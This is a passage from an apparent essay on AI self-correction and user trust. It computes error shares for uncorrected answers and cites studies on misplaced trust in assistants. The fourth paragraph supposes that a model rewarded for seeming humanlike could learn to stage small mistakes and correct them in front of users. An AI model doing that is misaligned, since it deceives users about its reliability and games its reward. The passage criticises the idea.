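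$$\frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

With Llama 3.1 8B's results from Yang and Jia's birthplace test (*e* = 50%, *r* = 26%, *f* = 3%), about 43% of the uncorrected answers are wrong, not much better than the original 50%. A reader who saw a few retractions and assumed that the model had checked everything else would be badly misled. With the fine-tuned model's results (*r* = 85%, *f* = 24%), the share falls to about 16%. A reader could then reasonably trust the uncorrected answers more, though still far from completely.

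Users can't easily estimate these rates for themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong.

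A model's own corrections are a poor substitute for such feedback because they cover only the errors it catches, and users may not look for the rest. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little charting experience used ChatGPT to make charts. They reported high trust and little intention to check the results, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws and ChatGPT often failed to point out problems. If a model admitted one flaw but missed the others, the admission could make users even less likely to check.

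A company could also exploit the trust that corrections earn. Sen and Lee cite a 2024 study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and more capable than agents that made none. A model rewarded for seeming humanlike and capable might learn to make small mistakes and then fix them in front of the user. This would be as dishonest as disguising a real error, because the model would be presenting a planned mistake as an accidental one.

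Repeated corrections may limit this effect. *When Robots Say No* describes an earlier experiment in which a robot kept making errors, and no apology, denial, explanation or promise restored trust to its original level. Users will probably trust a chatbot's opening lines less if it repeatedly has to retract them, however well it words the retractions.
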